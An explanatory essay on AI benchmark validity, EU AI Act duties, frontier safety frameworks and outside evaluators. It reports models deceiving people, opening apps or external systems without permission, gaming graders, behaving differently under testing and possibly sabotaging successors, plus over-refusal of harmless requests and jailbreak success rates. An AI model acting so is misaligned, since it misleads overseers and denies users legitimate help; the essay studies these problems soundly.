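Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics behind it. It only requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks "as appropriate". A company has to test its system and declare the results, but Article 15 does not oblige it to use any shared benchmark, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that the Act requires benchmarking.

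Article 13 is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how a system will perform in practice. It requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. If a high-risk medical assistant is much less accurate when patients describe their own symptoms, the instructions would seem to need to include that. A general chatbot that people ask about their headaches may well fall outside these rules, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its maker intended.

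Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Before first use, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. If such a rule applied to the school district, it would have to consider the children it planned to turn away, but it would not have to show that the policy benefited anyone.

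These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for what counts as appropriate accuracy or how to measure it.

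The rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), a note from another law firm, confirms that the amendments did not postpone them. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could have a significant impact across the EU. When the Commission decides whether to place a model in this group, it must consider benchmark results along with other criteria, such as the amount of computation used in training and the number of users, so a high score that attracts customers can also bring the developer extra obligations.

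The Act's introductory text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, says that benchmarks for this purpose "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This requirement is hard to meet, because MedQA scores did not predict how well people would do on ten cases about the same illnesses, and test questions have much less in common with risks to a whole continent.

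Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Regulators can ask for a detailed description of the methods and results. Companies that build products on the model must receive enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents include items such as the licence, the size of the model and its training data, but not evaluation results.

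### Who answers for the decision

The *Standards* divide responsibility between a test's developer and its user. In the kindergarten example, the developer has to show that the scores reflect readiness skills. The district has to interpret the scores properly and evaluate its policy of turning children away. Anyone who uses a test for a new purpose has to justify that use. The ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* fits this division, since it went against the employer that used the tests.

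AI benchmarks involve a third party, the company that developed the model, which usually didn't write the benchmark but publishes the score as a reason to buy. The benchmark's makers would have to justify the claim that it measures medical knowledge. If the model's developer tells hospitals that a high score means better diagnoses, the *Standards*' rule on promised benefits would require it to provide the evidence. The hospital would be responsible for checking how the model works with its own staff and patients, and whether the patients are better off.

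This division assumes that the hospital can run such a check, and a large one probably can. Participants in the trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' time and the design of the study must have cost much more. A small clinic may have nobody who can design a study, and the results could become outdated as soon as the developer replaced the model. The AI Act will give some help to companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model by requiring a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access the builder needs, while a clinic that buys the finished system gets the instructions for use.

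People who consult a chatbot at home have no institution to check the evidence for them. About one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite. Under the division in the *Standards*, these people, like the school district, would have to judge whether the evidence applies to them, but they have no way to do so.

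The *Standards* also tell test developers to warn against common or likely interpretations of scores if nobody has validated them. By the same reasoning, a company that knows many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms should either test how well people do when they use the model or make clear that its exam scores do not measure this. This seems fairer than leaving the matter to patients, because the company can afford a trial and one trial would serve millions of users.

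Buyers can also share the work. The *Standards* accept evidence from other places if there are many studies, the settings are similar and the results agree. In those conditions, a small local study may add little, or even mislead. Raman and colleagues propose a public database of language model trials, modelled on clinical trial registries, and a second database of which assumptions have held in which fields. They also recommend testing in stages. A hospital would start with an inexpensive comparison of the benchmark's questions with a sample of its patients' questions. It would run a trial only if earlier studies had left an important assumption untested.

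Results about particular models quickly become outdated. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available. Their findings about people may last longer, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter and will probably go on leaving some out, whichever model they use.

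## Benchmark scores as evidence that a model is safe

Developers also use test results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A clinic that chose a poor medical assistant can stop using it, but a developer cannot undo an attack someone has carried out with its model. The evidence therefore has to be good before release, when nobody has yet seen how people will use the model.

### From a test result to a release

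Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Most rely on thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to take extra precautions. OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's duties under Californian and EU law. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model (OpenAI, 2026).

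GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that it did. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI still released it that month, with stronger safeguards.

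| Step | GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Evaluations of the model's cybersecurity skills | The tests resemble the attacks that people fear |
| Claim about ability | The model meets the Critical threshold | The testers got the best out of the model |
| Safeguards | Protection against misuse, and monitoring | The safeguards work against people who try to get around them |
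| Release | OpenAI launched the model in September | The benefits justify the remaining risk |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, supports only part of the claim in the second row, because the threshold also covers finding unknown flaws and attacking well-defended systems. No test can establish the condition in the last row, which is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

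OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes writing such reasoning out in full. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any large reinforcement learning run, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Michael Kane listed the assumptions behind an algebra placement test in much the same way.

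Evidence that a model is safe comes from two kinds of test. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, so a low score is reassuring. Alignment tests measure whether it behaves as its developer and users intend, so a high score is reassuring. A developer that wants to release a model can get a low capability score by testing half-heartedly, for example by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts. It can get a high alignment score by training the model on situations like those in the test.

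### One model held back and one cleared

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

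A bad safety test result can stop a model's launch, even if the company expected the model to be a major improvement.

Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Jain also said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence raises scores on benchmarks that count finished tasks. If such a benchmark ignores how the tasks were finished, a model that opens an app without permission gets the same point as one that stops to ask. Developers who train for that score may then be training for the behaviour that their alignment tests penalise. This consequence would be traceable to the benchmark, which leaves out part of what it means to do a task well. Nobody has shown that this is what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

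In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

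The two views are consistent. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, scores approach the threshold gradually and the developer gets some warning, but if capability jumps, there may be no warning before the more capable model exists. Tests for novel weapons are also unusually hard to write. Nobody has an answer key for a weapon that does not exist, and nobody should make one, so testers have to use substitute tasks and judge how closely they resemble the real work.

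Anthropic's conclusion needs better tests than OpenAI's did. OpenAI's testers saw the model deceive people, and even a narrow test can reveal a fault. Anthropic had to conclude that an ability was absent, and how convincing that is depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability if the model had it.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly with both that score and the amount of computation used in training, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A developer could therefore build a larger model, do nothing new about safety, and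 announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

Those models are now old, but the bias benchmark BBQ shows the same pattern in Desai and colleagues' newer data. On DecodingTrust-Fair, however, scores tended to fall as knowledge rose.

A safety score can correlate with general ability and still be right. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers, which is a gain in safety. But the same model may be better at finding security flaws. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, it can't show whether the developer's precautions have kept up with the new dangers. When people read the score as evidence about those precautions, general ability is a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

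### Counting successful attacks

Many published safety scores are attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. A common kind of attack is the jailbreak, which rewrites a harmful request so that the model complies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that differences between these rates often don't show which system is safer. For a comparison to be meaningful, they argue, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, for example, would fail the first condition.

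Safety studies make this kind of mistake more easily, because some try each request once and others try it many times and keep the most harmful reply. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attack attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Two equally safe models could therefore have published rates of 5% and 64% if one was tested with a single attempt and the other with 20. Both rates are correct, but the first is closer to the risk from someone who tries once and gives up, and the second to the risk from a determined attacker.

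The rate also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as misbehaviour. The definition is precise and the count could be accurate, but the result would be irrelevant to safety. Most jailbreak studies use the more sensible definition that a model is safe if it refuses harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this definition too.

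### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful ones, even though it would be useless. To detect such excessive refusal, *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused more than a third of these outright.

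Llama 2 is an old model, and one model's errors are weak evidence of the effect of tests. Desai and colleagues found stronger evidence in a link, across 53 models, between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The link doesn't prove that refusal tests caused the problem, since a developer worried about bad publicity might make its models cautious without any test. But if a developer chooses between two versions of a model using a test with no harmless requests, it will prefer the one that refuses more, even if the extra refusals are mistakes.

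An overcautious model wastes the time of users with ordinary needs, such as a nurse who asks which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. If a developer chose that model because of its refusal score, the wasted time can be traced to the test. The test includes only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes them from harmless ones. Testers can fix this by including both kinds and reporting how often the model refuses each. They should not average the two rates, because that would let a developer offset dangerous answers with helpful ones.

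### When training hides the fault

When a model fails an alignment test, its developer will usually try to train it to remove the fault. The training may succeed, or it may only stop the model from showing the fault on the test.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe. A test catches 90% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It therefore passes 10 unsafe models and 810 safe ones, so about 1.2% of passing models are unsafe. If developers then train towards the test and it catches only 30% of unsafe models, 70 unsafe models pass along with the same 810 safe ones, and the unsafe share of passing models rises to about 8%.

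The general formula is

share of passing models that are unsafe = u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

where u is the share of all models that are unsafe, d is the share of unsafe models that the test catches, and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly fails. Without any test, the share would be 10%, so a pass on the weakened test hardly reduces the risk.

The training might instead have made 60 of the unsafe models safe, with the test still catching 90% of the remaining 40.

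| Invented case | Unsafe models in 1,000 | Models that pass | Unsafe models among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training towards the test | 100 | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| Training hides the fault in 60 models | 100 | 880 | 70 (8.0%) |
| Training cures the fault in 60 models | 40 | 868 | 4 (0.5%) |

In both of the lower rows, about 87% or 88% of models pass, up from 82%. A developer that looked only at the pass rate would see the same improvement in both, although the share of unsafe models among those that pass is about 17 times higher in one than in the other. This is an example of Goodhart's law. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs an audit test like the one researchers used in Texas, with situations not used in training. A model that no longer has the fault should pass that test too.

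Nobody knows the values of u and d for today's models, because nobody has a reliable list of which ones are unsafe. But there is evidence for the mechanism. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that studies whether models deceive their developers, found in work with OpenAI that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises that earlier work. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on tests of the finished model alone.

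### False assurance and false alarm

A safety test can pass an unsafe model, which gives false assurance, or fail a safe one, which is a false alarm. False assurance may lead to the release of a model that someone uses to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. False alarms can also do harm by delaying a model that would help doctors, or help security teams find flaws before criminals do. A company that holds back a safe model may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

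The invented figures show when a poor test is still worth using. Compared with releasing every model, the original test stops 90 unsafe models and holds up 90 safe ones, which is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more harm, on average, than holding up a safe one. The weakened test stops only 30 unsafe models and still holds up 90 safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than three times as much harm as holding up a safe model. That ratio is surely far higher than three if the danger is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it may well be lower if the danger is that a model swears at customers.

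This is a good reason to keep thresholds for the most serious dangers even when the tests behind them are poor, but it depends on developers taking no extra risks because a model passed. If a company responds to a good result by monitoring the model less closely or giving it access to more systems, the false assurance could do more harm than the test prevents. So it is safer to treat a pass as one condition among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such an arrangement. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely in internal use, and adds protection against misuse for outside users. These layers help most when they don't all depend on the same tests.

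Thresholds also require a company to say in advance which results would worry it. Without one, the people deciding whether to launch would have to weigh an ambiguous result with the launch date near and customers waiting. A written threshold doesn't remove that pressure, but it makes it easier for colleagues and outsiders to notice if the company backs away from it.

The weakness of such a threshold is that the company sets it and can change it. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. These changes made its practices stricter, but the only outside checks on a looser revision would have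 been the law and public criticism.

### What outside evaluators can correct

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators see more of their work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had asked project maintainers to review AI-written code, would have "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

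| Evaluator | What it examines | One limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much they speed up AI research | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof |
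| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models in training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators can correct a company's account of its own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 and the automation of research. It first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, then updated its review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's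 early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about a small difference in numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic added that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A difference of 0.03 hardly matters for the risk and is far too small to measure reliably. But saying that the speed-up was below two gives readers more confidence than the evidence supports, and only someone with the private report could have pointed this out.

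The projects at OpenAI go further and examine the tests themselves. Transluce's project is close to a validity study, since its staff will judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture the behaviour they are meant to detect. METR will look for misbehaviour that the existing tests and monitors missed. If it found 50 serious incidents and the monitors had flagged 15 of them, outsiders would have a first estimate (30%) of the detection rate, which the invented example had to assume. The estimate would be too high if there were other incidents that both METR and the monitors missed.

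They will also look at models earlier than most outside testers have. Until recently, external tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company it affected, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's four-month project will check four claims in OpenAI's safety argument, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards and that monitors would detect such plans in a model's reasoning. This follows Messick's advice that validation should be a continuing process, though four months is a short time for that.

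The public will see only part of what the evaluators find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had affected them and list important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgment on the central points. More disclosure would not have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

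Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews have publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which is evidence that METR does not simply approve what the company writes. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can say that a threshold has probably been crossed, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

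OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not yet met the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December, Apollo Research had said that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion.

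Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a few models, the models' written reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

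The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious of these limits. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, for example if the model sabotages the training of its successor. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. It can include its findings in the full, unredacted report that goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish them.

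## What an evaluation report could say about consequences, and whether it should

Few people who rely on a benchmark score will see an outside evaluator's full findings. They depend on what the makers and users of benchmarks publish. Researchers have designed several standard forms for reporting this information, which cover a benchmark's purpose fairly well but what happened after people started using it much less thoroughly.

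### What the existing forms cover

The best-known form is the Model Card, a short document that developers have released with their models since 2019. Bordes and colleagues say it covers a model's characteristics, its intended uses and its results for different groups of people, but has no structured way to document how testers got those results. A card may therefore warn against using a model for medical advice and also report the model's score on a medical exam, without explaining what conclusions the score can support.

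BetterBench, a 2024 checklist of 46 good practices, covers the benchmark itself, from design to retirement. The practices include explaining how people should and should not interpret the scores, and keeping a feedback channel open for users.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposed a template with entries for a benchmark's goal and intended impact, its audience, its limitations and its "out-of-scope uses", meaning applications or interpretations that misrepresent it. The template's entry for potential harm covers only the harm that might follow if a model does badly on the benchmark. For a test of toxic language, that would be the harm done by toxic text. If a developer raised a model's score on that test by training it to avoid any mention of race, people could not use the model to discuss racism, and the template has no entry for that kind of harm.

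Eval Factsheets, the 27-question form by Bordes and colleagues, puts warnings under known limitations. In their example for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, they warn that the benchmark is not suitable for judging the quality of production code because it has no tests of style, documentation or security. A buyer can act on a warning like that, but this one appeared in December 2025, more than four years after the benchmark.

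*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the form closest to Messick's thinking. It lists 45 questions for people who use a language model to grade other models' output, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did, and it cites Messick's view that a valid evaluation considers the consequences of using the scores. One question is about harm from incorrect results, and another is about harm from using the results to guide decisions. These come close to Messick's distinction between harm caused by a flaw and harm from acting on an accurate score. A further question is about how the evaluation's social impact compares with that of the alternatives. Messick recommended this comparison because side effects are hard to anticipate in isolation. These questions are all about possible consequences, and the list has none about what happened after the evaluation was used.

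*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers what others have already published about models, benchmarks and results, and shows readers what is missing. The framework behind it, derived from 52 papers, has a heading for "later use & maintenance", and the site has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published draft guidance on benchmark evaluations of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. One of the reporting practices is to qualify claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends qualifying them according to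 how people will use the model, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant whose work somebody checks but not for a system that acts alone.

| Form | Intended uses | Foreseeable misuse | Effects seen after release | When to retire the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Cards | Yes, of the model | Yes, of the model | No | No |
| BetterBench | Yes | How not to interpret scores | No, but a channel for feedback | Retirement is the last stage |
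| BenchmarkCards | Yes, with intended impact | Yes | No | No |
| Eval Factsheets | Yes | Under limitations | Only if listed as limitations | No |
| LLJ Cards | Yes, with intended audience | Yes, as possible harms | No | Only for evaluations that change over time |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes | As risk labels | A heading for later use | A voluntary status field |
| NIST's draft | As evaluation objectives | Through qualified claims | No listed practice | No listed practice |

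International guidance is narrower still. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, had completed its first best-practice document. That document (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator could follow it fully without reporting what a score means or how people used it.

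NIST has projects on real-world outcomes, but they concern AI systems rather than benchmarks. A March report by NIST (2026) covers monitoring systems after deployment, and a framework NIST (2026) announced in August is for assessing a system's real-world impact. A hospital that used both might well discover that its AI medical assistant gives bad advice, but it would still have to trace that advice back to the exam score that led it to buy the assistant.

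### The entries in a consequences record

Educational measurement has already worked out most of what the missing entries would contain. Michael Kane calls the chain of reasoning from a test performance to a decision an interpretation-and-use argument, and it usually has four steps. Suppose a software firm reads that a model scored 60% on SWE-bench Verified and decides to let it fix bugs. The firm is assuming that:

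1. a change that passes the hidden tests has fixed the bug (scoring);
2. a model that does well on these 500 problems would do about as well on others of the same kind (generalisation);
3. it would also do well on the firm's own code, which people have to read and maintain (extrapolation);
4. the firm is better off with the model than without it (decision).

Each assumption can fail on its own. Unfair tests undermine the scoring, leaked answers undermine the generalisation, and unreadable code undermines the extrapolation. The firm may lose money even if the first three assumptions hold, perhaps because its programmers spend more time checking the model's work than it saves them.

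The 2014 *Standards* add numbered duties. Standards 1.5 and 1.6 contain the rules on promised benefits, direct and indirect. Under these rules, anyone who promises a benefit should give due weight to contrary findings. Standard 1.25 turns the traceability rule into a duty to investigate whether a flaw in the test caused any unintended consequences. The comment on this standard makes whoever decides to use the test responsible for ensuring that the investigation happens.

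Standard 1.7 gets less attention in the dispute over consequences, but it applies well to AI. It requires anyone who claims that practice and coaching hardly affect a test's scores to document how much the scores change with them. Few benchmark makers could make that claim after the experiments on training models for the test task.

| Entry in the record | Basis | What somebody has to write |
|---|---|---|
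| Intended uses | Standards 1.1 and 1.3 | The conclusions and decisions the scores should support, and likely ones that nobody has checked |
| Theory of action | Standards 1.5 and 1.6 | The steps from score to benefit, with evidence for and against |
| Expected side effects | Standards 1.6 and 1.7 | What people who want a higher score will probably do, and what they may neglect |
| Indicators | Kane's most doubtful assumptions | A measurement that would show an assumption failing |
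| Observed effects | Standard 1.25 | What happened, and whether a flaw caused it: yes, no or not known |
| Withdrawal | Kane's argument | The result that would end a particular use |

The side effects should include what the test displaces. The *Standards* give the example of schools that move to computerised essay scoring because it is more consistent. The schools miss the chance to get that consistency by training teachers to grade better, which would also have improved teaching. Similarly, a research group that adopts an automatic coding benchmark may stop having experienced programmers read its models' code.

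The last entry follows from Kane's argument. If an assumption no longer holds, nobody should keep using the scores for a decision that depends on it. People would therefore withdraw a benchmark from that use, but not necessarily from others. For example, a test that no longer distinguishes between the best models may still distinguish between small ones.

### SWE-bench Verified at three dates

OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 contained much of such a record. Professional developers had screened the problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI expected the cleaner set to give a better estimate of a model's skill for its Preparedness Framework. It also warned that models had probably seen the problems in training, because they came from public code, and that people should use other evaluations as well.

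The rest of the record below is a reconstruction.

| Entry | August 2024 | Mid-2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Tracking risk at OpenAI | Also announcing and comparing models | OpenAI stops reporting the score |
| Theory of action | Cleaner problems give a better estimate of skill, so precautions come in time | A higher score means a more useful coding model | Fails for leading models, whose higher scores may reflect memory |
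| Expected side effects | Leaked answers; neglect of readable code | The same, and training on similar tasks | The same for any successor built from public code |
| Indicator: a leading model's score | 33% (GPT-4o) | 73% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 80.9% (best model) |
| Observed effects | None yet | Scores have more than doubled | Models reproduce official fixes |
| Traceable to a flaw? | Nothing to trace | Not known | Yes, to leaked answers and unfair tests |
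| Withdrawal | No condition set | An audit is due | Withdrawn as a measure of leading models |

The middle column is the most useful because it covers the period when a record could have changed what people did. Scores had more than doubled in under a year. Some of the rise surely came from improved skill, since the models of 2025 were much better at programming than GPT-4o, but nobody could tell from the scores how much.

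The flawed problems also mattered more as scores rose. OpenAI's audit eventually found about 82 of them among the 500. If no model could solve any of these, the share of a model's failures that they would account for is

82 / [500 × (1 − s)]

where s is the model's score. At 33%, a model fails 335 problems, and the flawed ones make up about a quarter of them. At 73% they make up about 60%, and at 80.9% about 86%. A fault that hardly affected comparisons at launch had come to dominate them, though the benchmark had not changed at all. These figures are upper limits as far as the 82 are concerned, because some models did solve unfair problems, apparently from memory.

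A withdrawal rule could use this arithmetic. Suppose OpenAI had committed at launch to audit a leading model's failures once flawed problems might explain half of them. With 82 flawed problems, a model reaches that point at a score of about 67%, which leading models had passed by May 2025, about nine months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. Nobody knew then that there were 82 flawed problems, but o3, the model whose failures OpenAI later audited, was already out. Reading 30 randomly chosen o3 failures would have been enough to distinguish a flawed share near 60% from one near 10%.

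The case for withdrawal was weaker for small models. If a model scored 30% in February 2026, the flawed problems would account for at most about a quarter of its failures, so the score could still give a rough idea of its progress, provided the model had not memorised the fixes too.

### What anyone could have foreseen

OpenAI foresaw the leaked answers and warned about them at launch. The neglect of readability was just as predictable, because the hidden tests only run the code. HumanEval had the same gap three years earlier, and the *Standards* name experience in other settings as a basis for anticipating side effects. It was also easy to predict that developers would advertise high scores.

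The size of these effects was harder to predict. Before METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes, a guess of 10% would have been about as defensible as a guess of 80%. No one could have worked out from the launch announcement how many flawed problems an audit would find, since OpenAI had organised the screening to remove them.

Some effects that are easy to imagine are almost impossible to observe. Firms may hire fewer junior programmers because AI models code well, but the models would probably code well without SWE-bench Verified, and nobody could determine the benchmark's contribution from payroll records. The report's entry for this effect might always be "not known".

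It seems reasonable for authors to list what may go wrong and, for each problem, a measurement that would reveal it. They should not state the size of an effect until somebody has measured it.

### Four objections to requiring a record

The SWE-bench history only partly answers the objection that effects are hard to predict. It is one case, and it is easy to annotate now that the outcome is known. Most benchmarks never become popular, so their makers would be forecasting uses that never occur. A forecast that lists every possible misuse would also be unhelpful, because it would be right almost regardless of what happened.

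Authors also lack data on how their benchmarks are used. Anyone can download a public benchmark, run it in private and act on the result without telling the authors. A university team, for example, has no way to learn that a bank chose a model by its score. This is a decisive objection to making authors responsible for reporting observed effects, but not to having them state the intended uses, which nobody knows better than they do.

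The objection that such statements turn into boilerplate has some precedent. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, and it accepted nearly 1,900 papers that year. Authors could write that the question did not apply to their work. A year later, the conference replaced the statement with a lighter requirement, a checklist that includes a question about negative effects on society. It is unclear how far this applies to benchmarks. The rule covered everything from pure theory to image generators, and a theorist may have had little to say, whereas a benchmark exists so that people can act on its scores.

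The sample cards by Sokol and colleagues show how easily boilerplate gets written even when reporting is voluntary. Their card for the bias benchmark BBQ gives the out-of-scope use as "Deploying models without addressing biases". That is good advice for any bias benchmark, but it doesn't warn buyers about the particular risk with BBQ, which is mistaking a model's reasoning for a lack of prejudice. A sentence that could appear unchanged in another benchmark's record probably isn't worth writing. The HumanEval factsheet is better because it lists what that benchmark leaves out.

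Blank entries may be a bigger problem than generic ones. Reuel and colleagues applied their form to 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 published results. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields filled (10.7%), and the field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was always empty. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, results were available from both the model's developer and outsiders. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers had filled in none.

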